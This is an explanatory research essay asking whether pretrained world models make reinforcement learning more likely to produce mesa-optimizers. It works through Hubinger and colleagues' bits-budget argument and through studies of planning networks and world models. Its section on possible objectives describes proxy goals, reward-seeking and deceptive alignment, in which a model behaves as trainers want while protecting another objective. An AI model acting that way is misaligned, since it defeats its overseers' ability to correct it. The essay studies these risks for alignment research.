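# Do pretrained world models make it easier for later reinforcement learning to produce mesa-optimizers?

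## What a learned optimizer is, and where pretraining comes in

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine-learning process, itself a kind of optimizer, produces a model that also optimizes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using the Greek prefix *mesa* to mean one level below, as the opposite of *meta*. They asked when training would produce such a model and what objective the model would pursue. Developers now train a large language model to predict a large amount of text before rewarding it for reaching goals. By then, the model has already learned a good deal about the world and how people pursue goals in it. Training with rewards may therefore need to change the model much less to turn it into an optimizer. However, a model that already acts well may gain little from search.

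### One maze, two networks

Suppose a network has to output a path through a maze. Gradient descent scores its attempts and adjusts its weights a little at a time to improve the score. Here gradient descent is the *base optimizer*, the training process that adjusts a model's weights, and the score is the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training could produce either of two quite different networks. One stores the turns to the exit in its weights (left, left, right and so on). The other stores a procedure that generates possible routes, checks which of them lead to the exit, and outputs one that does. Both behave the same way on the training maze, but on a new maze the stored turns lead into a wall, while the searching network can still find a path.

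A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents, called its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, not a small agent somewhere in the weights.

Nothing guarantees that the two objectives match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training mazes in which every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A network that searches for routes to red things earns exactly as much as one that searches for routes to doors. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behavior that a network with those weights produces, and assuming that the network is perfect at its own search, they put the relation like this:

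$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The base optimizer selects weights by the behavior they produce. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects selection only through that behavior, so any mesa-objective that produces the same behavior in training will do equally well.

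Evolution is the usual analogy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), evolution gave humans hunger rather than the specific behavior of opening a fridge and eating a slice of cheese, which the brain works out for itself. Hubinger and colleagues also use the analogy, but warn that it would not survive close scrutiny.

### Learning from reward and learning from prediction

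Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule (here a neural network) that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The policy attempts the task many times. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*, and a reward function scores it. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable, and repeats the process with the updated policy.

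The maze with the doors has a *sparse reward*, meaning one that comes rarely. Here it is a single 1 or 0 at the end, which doesn't show which turns helped. This makes learning hard for a network that starts from random weights, because if no rollout reaches a door, every rollout scores 0 and training has nothing to amplify. Learning a strategy therefore depends heavily on its *starting probability*, the chance that the model samples it before reinforcement learning begins. A common measure of what a model can already reach by sampling is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

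In *pretraining*, which comes before any of this, developers show the model a stretch of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous corpus, and the model never receives a reward for reaching a goal. The result is still a policy in the technical sense, because writing a token is an action and the model assigns each token a probability. Much of the text records people planning, proving, debugging and bargaining, so the model will sometimes sample those strategies too, which a network with random weights would almost never do.

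Prediction on this scale also gives the model a *world model*, meaning knowledge it can use to predict what follows from a situation or an action. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model, whatever its architecture, as a model that predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve, given the history of an interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions.

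In a game-playing agent, the world model can be a separate component. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) describes networks that generate the next frame patch by patch from past frames and the player's actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses MuZero as an example of a planning agent. MuZero runs a tree search over a model of its environment and picks the action with the best predicted long-run consequences. It is an optimizer by design because its designers wrote the tree search, whereas the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns search that training produces without anyone having built it in.

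In a language model, the corresponding knowledge is stored in the same weights that predict the next token. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes this knowledge explicit by having a language model predict what an agent will observe after acting. For example, the model has to reason through memory allocation and array sizes to predict that a certain Python script will cause an out-of-memory error, and it has to produce the screen that appears after the agent taps a phone. Ordinary pretraining does not guarantee such accuracy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that a model can learn to predict plausible sequences without learning accurately what actions do, but adds that further training on records of interaction can help.

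Search requires both predictions and a way to rank outcomes, and even an excellent world model may provide only the predictions. For example, it may predict that one corridor leads to the exit and another to a dead end, but contain nothing that ranks exits above dead ends.

### Two places for search

*Search* here means generating possible actions or plans, evaluating them against an objective and choosing among them. A language model can do this in its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input) or in reasoning it writes out before answering.

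Search in the activations leaves no direct trace in the output, so researchers have to infer it from measurements. It is also limited in length, because a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, has a fixed number of layers and can take only a fixed number of steps before it must emit a token. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues from this limit that we shouldn't expect to find a tidy tree search inside such a network, since a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts would make better use of those steps. It compares the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who hardly calculates but has instincts that come from years of slower calculation. A network of this kind has an *amortized policy*, meaning that it produces a good action directly because training has already done the work that search would do. The essay also concludes that there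 is no sharp line between networks that search and networks that do not.

Written reasoning loosens the limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can write down a plan, find a fault in it and try another until the text ends. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that an ability to save and recall intermediate results would favor mesa-optimization, though their example was the recurrent network, which carries activations from one time step to the next. Their definition requires *internal* search, but it seems artificial to treat the text as external when the model writes it, reads it back and acts on it. A more serious difficulty is that a text can look like a search without being one. The alternatives in the text count as search only if weighing them affects what the model finally does.

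### A strict definition and a looser one

Under the strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system's effects alone do not make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person optimized its design, but the cap itself runs no algorithm to do this.

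The looser definition requires only behavior that is reliably directed at a goal, by whatever means. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in *Selection vs Control* that the strict definition includes processes that select among candidates but excludes those that only steer, such as thermostats. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski described a continuum that runs from brute-force search through search with heuristics, efficient iterative methods such as Newton's, methods that compute a solution directly as calculus does, and decision trees to lookup tables. It is hard to say where on this scale search stops, or why that should matter to anyone concerned with consequences, since two equally effective systems are equally worrying whatever goes on inside them. Demski does allow that whether a system searches might matter less than whether it represents its objective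 separately from its world model and combines the two to plan.

Hubinger defended the strict definition in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. He argued that a model that searches and one that relies on a bundle of heuristics may behave identically in training, then generalize quite differently. Which one training produces depends on which internals gradient descent favors, and we can't estimate that without describing what an optimizer looks like inside. This seems right when the question is what training produces, but the looser definition is better for asking what could go wrong afterwards.

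The two definitions call for different evidence. Behavior in unfamiliar situations can support the looser one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B on grid mazes drawn in text, where it had to move to a goal one step at a time. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the mazes, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all of its 100 runs. When the door was removed and the key had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association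 competed with the goal in the prompt.

Such tests have known weaknesses: a model that has the goal may fail because it lacks the ability, and a model with a different goal may behave well when that serves its goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small networks that extract a given piece of information from the model's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze that was right for about 70% of cells. About 82% of the model's moves were optimal on this decoded map, as were, on average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it. These results are what one would expect of a planner, but they do not yet show that the model uses the map or the plan, because changing the activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes read, did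 not change its behavior.

Bush and colleagues came closer to the strict definition with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can ruin a level. The network learned by reinforcement learning and had no explicit world model. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when acting. Their probes detected planned routes square by square. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the probes showed the network abandoning routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers added the pattern for a needlessly long walk to the network's activations, the agent took the long way in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. This is strong evidence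 that the plans cause the behavior. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans rests on examples, though, and no experiment isolated a represented objective that could be swapped for another, which would complete the case that the network meets the strict definition.

### Three questions

Hubinger and colleagues largely focus on reinforcement learning, though they say mesa-optimizers might appear in other kinds of machine learning as well. They don't discuss a separate stage in which a model learns to predict before it is trained on reward. In their toy model, the base optimizer has a single limited amount of effort to spread across everything the finished model can do. The assumption this makes about how developers will train models is implicit in their setup. They come closest to discussing pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in a passage on tasks that involve people,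 where they suggest that a model able to reason about human optimizers could use the same mechanisms to do its own optimization.

Pretraining splits the single budget in two, which breaks the assumption but does not by itself remove the worry about mesa-optimizers. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls the plausibility arguments of 2019 "merely illustrative", meaning that refuting one of them does not show that training will produce no misaligned optimizer. The effects of two-stage training therefore need their own analysis, which divides into three questions.

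1. Does pretraining make search cheaper for reward to produce?
2. Does reward still favor search when a capable policy already exists?
3. What objective would the search serve?

The answers can differ. Pretraining might supply nearly all the parts of a planner, so that a few rewarded rollouts would be enough to assemble them, but also supply an amortized policy so good that assembling them earns no extra reward. Or search might be easy to assemble and useful, but serve exactly the task that the developers intended.

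The answer to each question may also depend on how much reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger argued that training on prediction alone should yield "a predictor, not an agent". In this account, a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then mostly brings out a persona, a character that the model can already imitate, and only a large amount, on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, is likely to create coherent agents with long-term goals. In early 2024 Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10% from pretraining alone, 10 to 15% from personas that reinforcement learning selects by accident, and 20 to 25% from long-horizon reinforcement learning. By late 2025 the estimate for pretraining alone had fallen to 1 to 5%. These are all one researcher's judgments.

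The question about the objective has the widest range of possible answers. The search might serve the intended task, or a proxy such as reaching the red things in the maze. It might serve whatever the model believes its grader rewards, which is called *reward-seeking*. Or it might serve an unrelated objective that the model protects by behaving as its trainers want until later, which is called *deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment requires *situational awareness*, which means the model knows that it is an AI model and whether it is being trained, tested or used. A maze-solver that starts from random weights could get this knowledge only from its own training, while a language model can learn much of it from text about AI before it receives its first reward.

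## The 2019 argument for learned optimizers, and which terms pretraining changes

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that training can do only a limited amount of work, and teaching a network to search can use that work better than teaching it the right behavior for each situation separately. They expressed this in a short formula with a separate term for each part of the work, so we can check which terms change when the model has already learned to predict.

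### A budget measured in bits

The formula measures work in bits, each of which halves the space of possible policies. Picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them by tuning the network during training, or the network can supply them by searching for a good action in its current situation as it runs.

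Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, or instances, and that each calls for a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a search worth $x$ bits into the network uses up $f(x)$ of them. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into direct tuning, which training has to divide among the $N$ instances because they have nothing in common. The search needs no such division, since the network can apply all of it to whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore gets

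$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the $x$ that makes this total largest. The cost $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$, and the computing power available to the running network sets an upper limit on $x$.

A network that never searches gets $P/N$ bits per instance. Search does better if $x$ is greater than $f(x)/N$, that is, if $N$ is greater than $f(x)/x$. Suppose that a search that adds 20 bits per instance takes 12,000 bits of tuning to build. With 100 kinds of instance, building it takes 120 bits of tuning away from each, which is more than the search adds. With 1,000 kinds, it takes away only 12, so search does better, provided that $P$ is at least 12,000. As $N$ grows, the tuning term shrinks toward zero while $x$ stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants and animals. Evolution had to tune plants' behavior directly,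 so that behavior is very simple, whereas animals' brains can work out what to do in places their ancestors never saw.

Small transformers show something like the effect of $N$. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. A network can predict the next ball by storing every mix and identifying the urn, or by estimating the mix from the balls drawn so far, which also works for an urn the network has never seen. The networks behaved as if they had stored the mixes when there were few urns, and estimated the mix when there were many. The same happened with linear regression and a classification task. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity, because the stored solution fits the training tasks better but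 becomes more complex with every task added. These results support only one part of the 2019 argument, that variety favors working out answers at run time over storing them, because estimating a mix doesn't involve searching for a plan.

### Short programs and fast ones

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument can apply even when the environment has little variety. Storing every turn of the route through a long maze takes more space than storing a general method for finding paths, so training that favors short descriptions might produce a network that uses the general method even if it has only seen one maze.

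After pretraining, the relevant length is that of the change to the existing weights, which can be tiny. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which fixed random matrices spread across a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a math word problem benchmark, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change, perhaps just toward longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

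*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gives another sign that a base model may be missing very little. When a base model was given the first 20 tokens, about one sentence, of a solution from a version trained with rewards, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. Both results suggest that reward can bring out a complicated behavior while adding very little to the model, though neither establishes that the behavior is search.

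Pretraining also shortens the description of the alternatives to search. If a pretrained model already acts well by habit, reinforcement learning doesn't need to change it, so no additional description is needed. The compression argument now favors the policy closest to the pretrained model, which may or may not search.

The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives reason to doubt that compression ever favored search much in neural networks. Short programs are often slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably among the shortest sorting programs but is too slow to be practical. Gradient descent selects for weights that do well within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, rather than for the shortest program, and computation used to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct policy. The essay makes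 an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut competes with search.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favor mesa-optimizers. They expected a penalty on computing time to work against them, because the base optimizer would then do more of the optimization in advance. Next-token prediction strictly limits computing time and supplies an enormous number of examples for preparing good responses in advance. In this respect, pretraining discourages search in the activations.

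The time limit discourages search much less in written reasoning, where it is looser. Developers set the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning, and they often keep it small if long answers score better. If Morris and colleagues are right that a handful of parameters can make a model write at greater length, then a handful is also enough to escape the time limit.

### A path that gradient descent can follow

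Gradient descent can find a high-scoring network only if a series of small improvements leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. They saw it as a particular obstacle for optimizers, because a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, proposing plans does not improve a network's performance if the network cannot predict their outcomes.

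One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues, argued that to work in new situations, search has to identify the available options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. The commenter thought it very unclear that a mesa-optimizer would do all three well enough. This is a serious objection for a network trained from scratch on reward. But a pretrained model learns much about options and consequences because they help it predict text, whether or not it ever uses them to plan. It also has concepts by which to judge outcomes, though nothing yet selects one of them as the objective. Training on reward still has to connect these parts, but each partial connection is more likely to increase reward immediately.

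This is the clearest case of pretraining helping search, and experiments support it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They next trained the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The better a model had predicted human moves, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Weakly pretrained models made only limited gains from reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, followed the same pattern.

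The intermediate stage had taught these models the written form of search, so they did not have to discover it from nothing. After reinforcement learning, they considered more and better alternatives but looked no further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves. $f(x)$ may therefore depend on what kind of search the $x$ bits come from, and after pretraining it may be low for breadth but still high for depth.

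### Predicting people who plan

The remaining factor is human modeling. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a model could reuse its machinery for reasoning about human optimizers to do its own optimization. They added that to predict human behavior, a model might need something like human judgment, including motives for preferring one decision to another. In 2019 this applied to tasks that happened to involve people, but it applies to nearly everything in pretraining on text, since people wrote most of the text.

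One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesize. The comparison seems weaker for language models, because they output the same kind of thing they predict. For example, an accurate continuation of a chess player's written analysis is itself chess analysis. Another commenter objected that a policy which uses optimization to predict other agents contains an optimizer without being one. That distinction holds for a model that only predicts, but it is less certain to hold after training with rewards, which could lead the model to use the same optimization to choose its own actions.

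A model can also predict a planner with less computation by learning what plans usually look like and skipping the planning. One participant in the discussion, who defended a version of the human-modeling argument, still called it "pretty speculative". Pretraining clearly makes the argument relevant to far more of what a model learns, but it doesn't make it any more certain that modeling optimization leads to performing it.

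### The budget after pretraining

The 2019 formula has no term for what a model can do before the rewards begin. The adaptation that follows is this report's own. Let $P$ now stand for the bits that reinforcement learning supplies, and leave $N$ and $x$ as they were. Pretraining then makes two changes. It lowers the cost of search from $f(x)$ to a smaller amount $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$, because prediction has already paid for the world model. It also gives the model $b$ bits of competence on every instance without any search. Each instance now gets

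$$\frac{P - f_{\text{pre}}(x)}{N} + x + b$$

bits. The model has the $b$ bits whether it searches or not, so they make no difference to which $x$ gives the largest total. They start to matter when the reward has a ceiling. If a task needs $R$ bits and pays nothing for more, then search earns additional reward only if $P/N + b$ falls short of $R$.

Take $P = 10{,}000$, $N = 1{,}000$ and a search worth $x = 20$ bits. All the numbers are invented.

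| | Cost of the search | Competence before reward ($b$) | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 12,000 | 0 | 10 | Unaffordable |
| After pretraining | 500 | 25 | 35 | 54.5 |

When training starts from scratch, the search needs more than the whole budget, so training can only tune, and each instance gets $10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$ bits. After pretraining, tuning alone brings each instance to $10 + 25 = 35$ bits. If training instead uses 500 on the search, 9,500 is left for tuning, and each instance reaches $9.5 + 20 + 25 = 54.5$ bits.

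If a task needs 30 bits, the network trained from scratch fails, but the pretrained model succeeds without search, so reward does not favor search. If the task needs 50 bits, the pretrained model reaches only 35 bits without search, but succeeds with it. Above 54.5 bits, it fails even with search. Pretraining has therefore made search feasible while removing the need for it on easier tasks, and a larger $b$ would shift the range in which search helps toward still harder tasks.

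Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found a similar range in their experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcement learning added real capability, measured by pass@128, only on tasks slightly harder than those covered in pretraining. It added none on tasks the model had already mastered or on tasks too far from anything it knew. However, they measured capability gains of any kind, and search is only one possible source of such gains.

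Some tasks leave $b$ close to zero no matter how much pretraining a model has had. A comment on the forum version gives the example of a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the result after each turn. The first bit of the string after ten turns decides who wins. Good habits seem useless in this game, so a player would have to look ahead. Most paid work is far more regular, so the size of $b$ matters a lot in practice. The later discussion of amortized policies covers direct evidence on how well models do without search.

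The number of instances may need adjusting too. Another commenter noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, handled many tasks with the same policy of predicting text, which contradicts the assumption that each instance needs its own policy. If tuning on one instance carries over to others, the 1,000 instances in the example might behave like 400 separate ones. Tuning would then supply 25 bits to each instead of 10, and the pretrained model would reach 50 bits without any search. The case for search on the harder task therefore weakens as the instances share more, and pretraining tends to increase this sharing.

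### Where the arithmetic may fail

Adding $x$ and $b$ assumes that search and existing competence contribute different things. If the search mostly finds actions that the model would have taken anyway, its 20 bits might add only five, for a total of 39.5, which is too few for the task that needs 50. Search over a faulty world model could do harm by selecting plans that look good only because the predictions are wrong. The sum can also be too low, since a model with a good sense of which options are promising can get much more out of the same amount of search.

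These bits are hard to count. One commenter asked how often gradient descent halves the search space, and another proposed using the share of all possible weight settings that achieve a loss at least as low as the trained network's. That gives a definition, but the share is very hard to measure for a network with billions of weights. Reinforcement learning at least has an upper limit, because a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per rollout, as Morris and colleagues point out. They trained on GSM8K's 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, and fewer to the extent that the model's successes were predictable.

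A few bits can still be enough to select a complex behavior if the model already has most of what it needs. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that considers $m$ rules equally likely and then sees an example that only one of them fits. The example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if its label is just yes or no. The label has to be surprising for this to happen, and a yes-or-no label still provides at most one bit on average. But if pretraining has left a model with 1,000 equally likely ways of responding, one of which is a working search, then singling out the search takes only about ten bits. Constructing it from random weights would take far more. In practice, the number of bits needed depends on the search's starting probability, which the formula leaves out.

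Another doubtful assumption is that $f$ does not depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justified it by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that works much the same way wherever it is applied. A commenter called this plainly false, because efficient search exploits the structure of its problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections all run one way and never form a loop. Someone replied that $f$ does vary with the environment, but that the amount of optimization a task needs varies more. If each kind of instance requires its own way of searching, $f$ grows with $N$ and the advantage of search shrinks. Pretraining may reduce this problem, since a model trained on text about many fields has some knowledge of what to look for in each.

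The assumption did hold in one very simple case. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The networks could either memorize the processes or learn a general method of counting what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Once there were enough processes for the general method to appear first, the training time it needed no longer depended on the number of processes. As with the urns, though, this method uses counting rather than search.

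The same experiment counts against the last assumption, that training compares every value of $x$ and picks the best. Which circuit formed faster determined whether a network went straight to memorizing or learned the general method first. With an intermediate number of processes, the network learned the general method first, even though memorizing would eventually give a lower training loss.

Speed also matters in the worked example. On the task that needs 30 bits, tuning alone succeeds only after reinforcement learning has supplied 5,000 bits, while search would take the model past 30 as soon as training had supplied the 500 bits needed to build it. Search could therefore appear first on a task that ends up not needing it. But if a partly built search adds no reward while every step of tuning adds a little, gradient descent will favor tuning and may never build the search. A procedure that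 appears first also doesn't necessarily last. With enough further training, Gibson and colleagues' networks in the intermediate range dropped the general method and memorized the processes.

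## What reward builds alone, and what prediction builds alone

The formula for the budget after pretraining assumes that prediction has already built part of a search. Networks trained only on reward or only on prediction give some idea of how large that part is. A small network learned to plan in Sokoban from reward alone, but it took a great many attempts at that one game. Language models trained only to predict text also plan a little, but only over a few words and toward targets that change with the text.

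### A planner trained from scratch

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network that later researchers analyzed. Each Sokoban level was a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and four targets. The network gained 10 for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The reward was therefore less sparse than the single 1 or 0 in the maze with the doors.

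The best version has three layers, each with a memory that persists from one move to the next, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Guez and colleagues gave it no model of the game and no tree search, but its architecture suits the game. Its memory has a place for every square of the board, and its layers pass information between neighboring squares. This version solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps and 99% after a billion. A network with a similar memory but no spatial layout solved 5% and 74% at the same points.

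The trained network behaved like a planner. When it had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It also did almost as well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on 900,000 did of theirs. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps because its easier levels prepare the network for the harder ones.

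An attempt lasts at most 120 steps, so a billion steps means more than eight million attempts. Planning appears earlier. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy, with 1.29 million weights, and found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that extra thinking time began to help within 70 million steps of training. That is still at least 580,000 attempts, and the resulting planner can only play Sokoban. The 13-parameter training on math problems described earlier used about 90,000 rollouts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the language model didn't have to learn arithmetic from its rewards.

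### How the network finds a route

Bush and colleagues trained their network of this type on 250 million moves. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board itself. When the player had to stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate during those steps as the network kept computing.

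Besides the earlier walking experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to make the network push a box along a needlessly long route. They succeeded in 56 to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32% when they used random patterns. During the first 50 million moves of training, extra thinking time reliably helped only once the plans had become easy to decode. They conclude that the network runs something like a bidirectional search that extends several routes at once, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

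In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network formed plans, which predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes made the player walk in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. But the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time.

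Some of the same researchers later found both, or something close to both, when they read the algorithm from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). In many of the network's channels, a high activation at a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. Small sets of weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative activation, which the same weights carry back along the route until the route disappears and another can form. If two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

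These weights contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push moves a box and that walls stop it. The network learned this from reward, because routes that ignored these facts failed, and it never had to predict the next state of the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer. It comes close to the strict definition, because it generates routes, eliminates bad ones and chooses among the rest according to activations that spread from the targets. However, the strength of a route does not reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. It therefore accounts for the step penalty, which is part of its objective, through the timing of the search and does not represent it as a score. This affects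 whether the network meets the strict definition, but it hardly affects the main result that internal planning does not require pretraining.

### Varied goals require a world model

The Sokoban network learned only the part of a world model that one game required. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a wide range of goals needs a much more complete one. The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the rules never change and the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal along with the history so far, and always responds to the same input with the same action.

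A goal may consist of several subgoals in order, such as reaching one place and then another, and may offer alternatives. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has to be competent at all goals up to depth $n$, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An estimate $\hat{P}$, computed from nothing but the agent's choices, then satisfies

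$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any $n$ greater than 1. The proof works by offering the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability, and the agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 tries, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent will usually pick the likelier. Repeating the question with other thresholds shows where its choice switches, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

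For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, the error at depth 101 is at most about 0.22. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, however, the limit at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent may know very little about that event.

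Sokoban violates two of these demanding conditions, because the network has only one goal and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fell short of the required competence in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

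Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

A policy that becomes broadly competent at long tasks through training must therefore contain a world model, whether it learned the model from reward or inherited it from pretraining. Inheriting it seems far more efficient, because pretraining provides a correction at every token, while a sparse reward often provides one only once per rollout. An inherited model can also serve many objectives, since an accurate world model is in principle enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective.

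As Richens and colleagues note, the theorem does not establish that the agent uses its world model to plan. A huge table of the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions without searching. The theorem thus supports the claim that pretraining supplies something reward would otherwise have to build, but leaves open whether the finished agent searches or has an amortized policy.

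### Optimization inside a sequence predictor

Researchers had applied the term mesa-optimizer to pure predictors before anyone had taken the Sokoban network apart. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item $s_{t+1}$ came from the previous item $s_t$ by a linear rule that differed from one sequence to the next. To predict well, a network had to estimate the rule from the items seen so far. The hypothesis was that it does this by adjusting a small internal model $\Phi$ to reduce the error

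$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2$$

They proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on this error. The construction requires each position to hold the previous item next to the current one, so that later layers can compare a prediction with what followed. The first layer of real transformers learned to do this copying during training.

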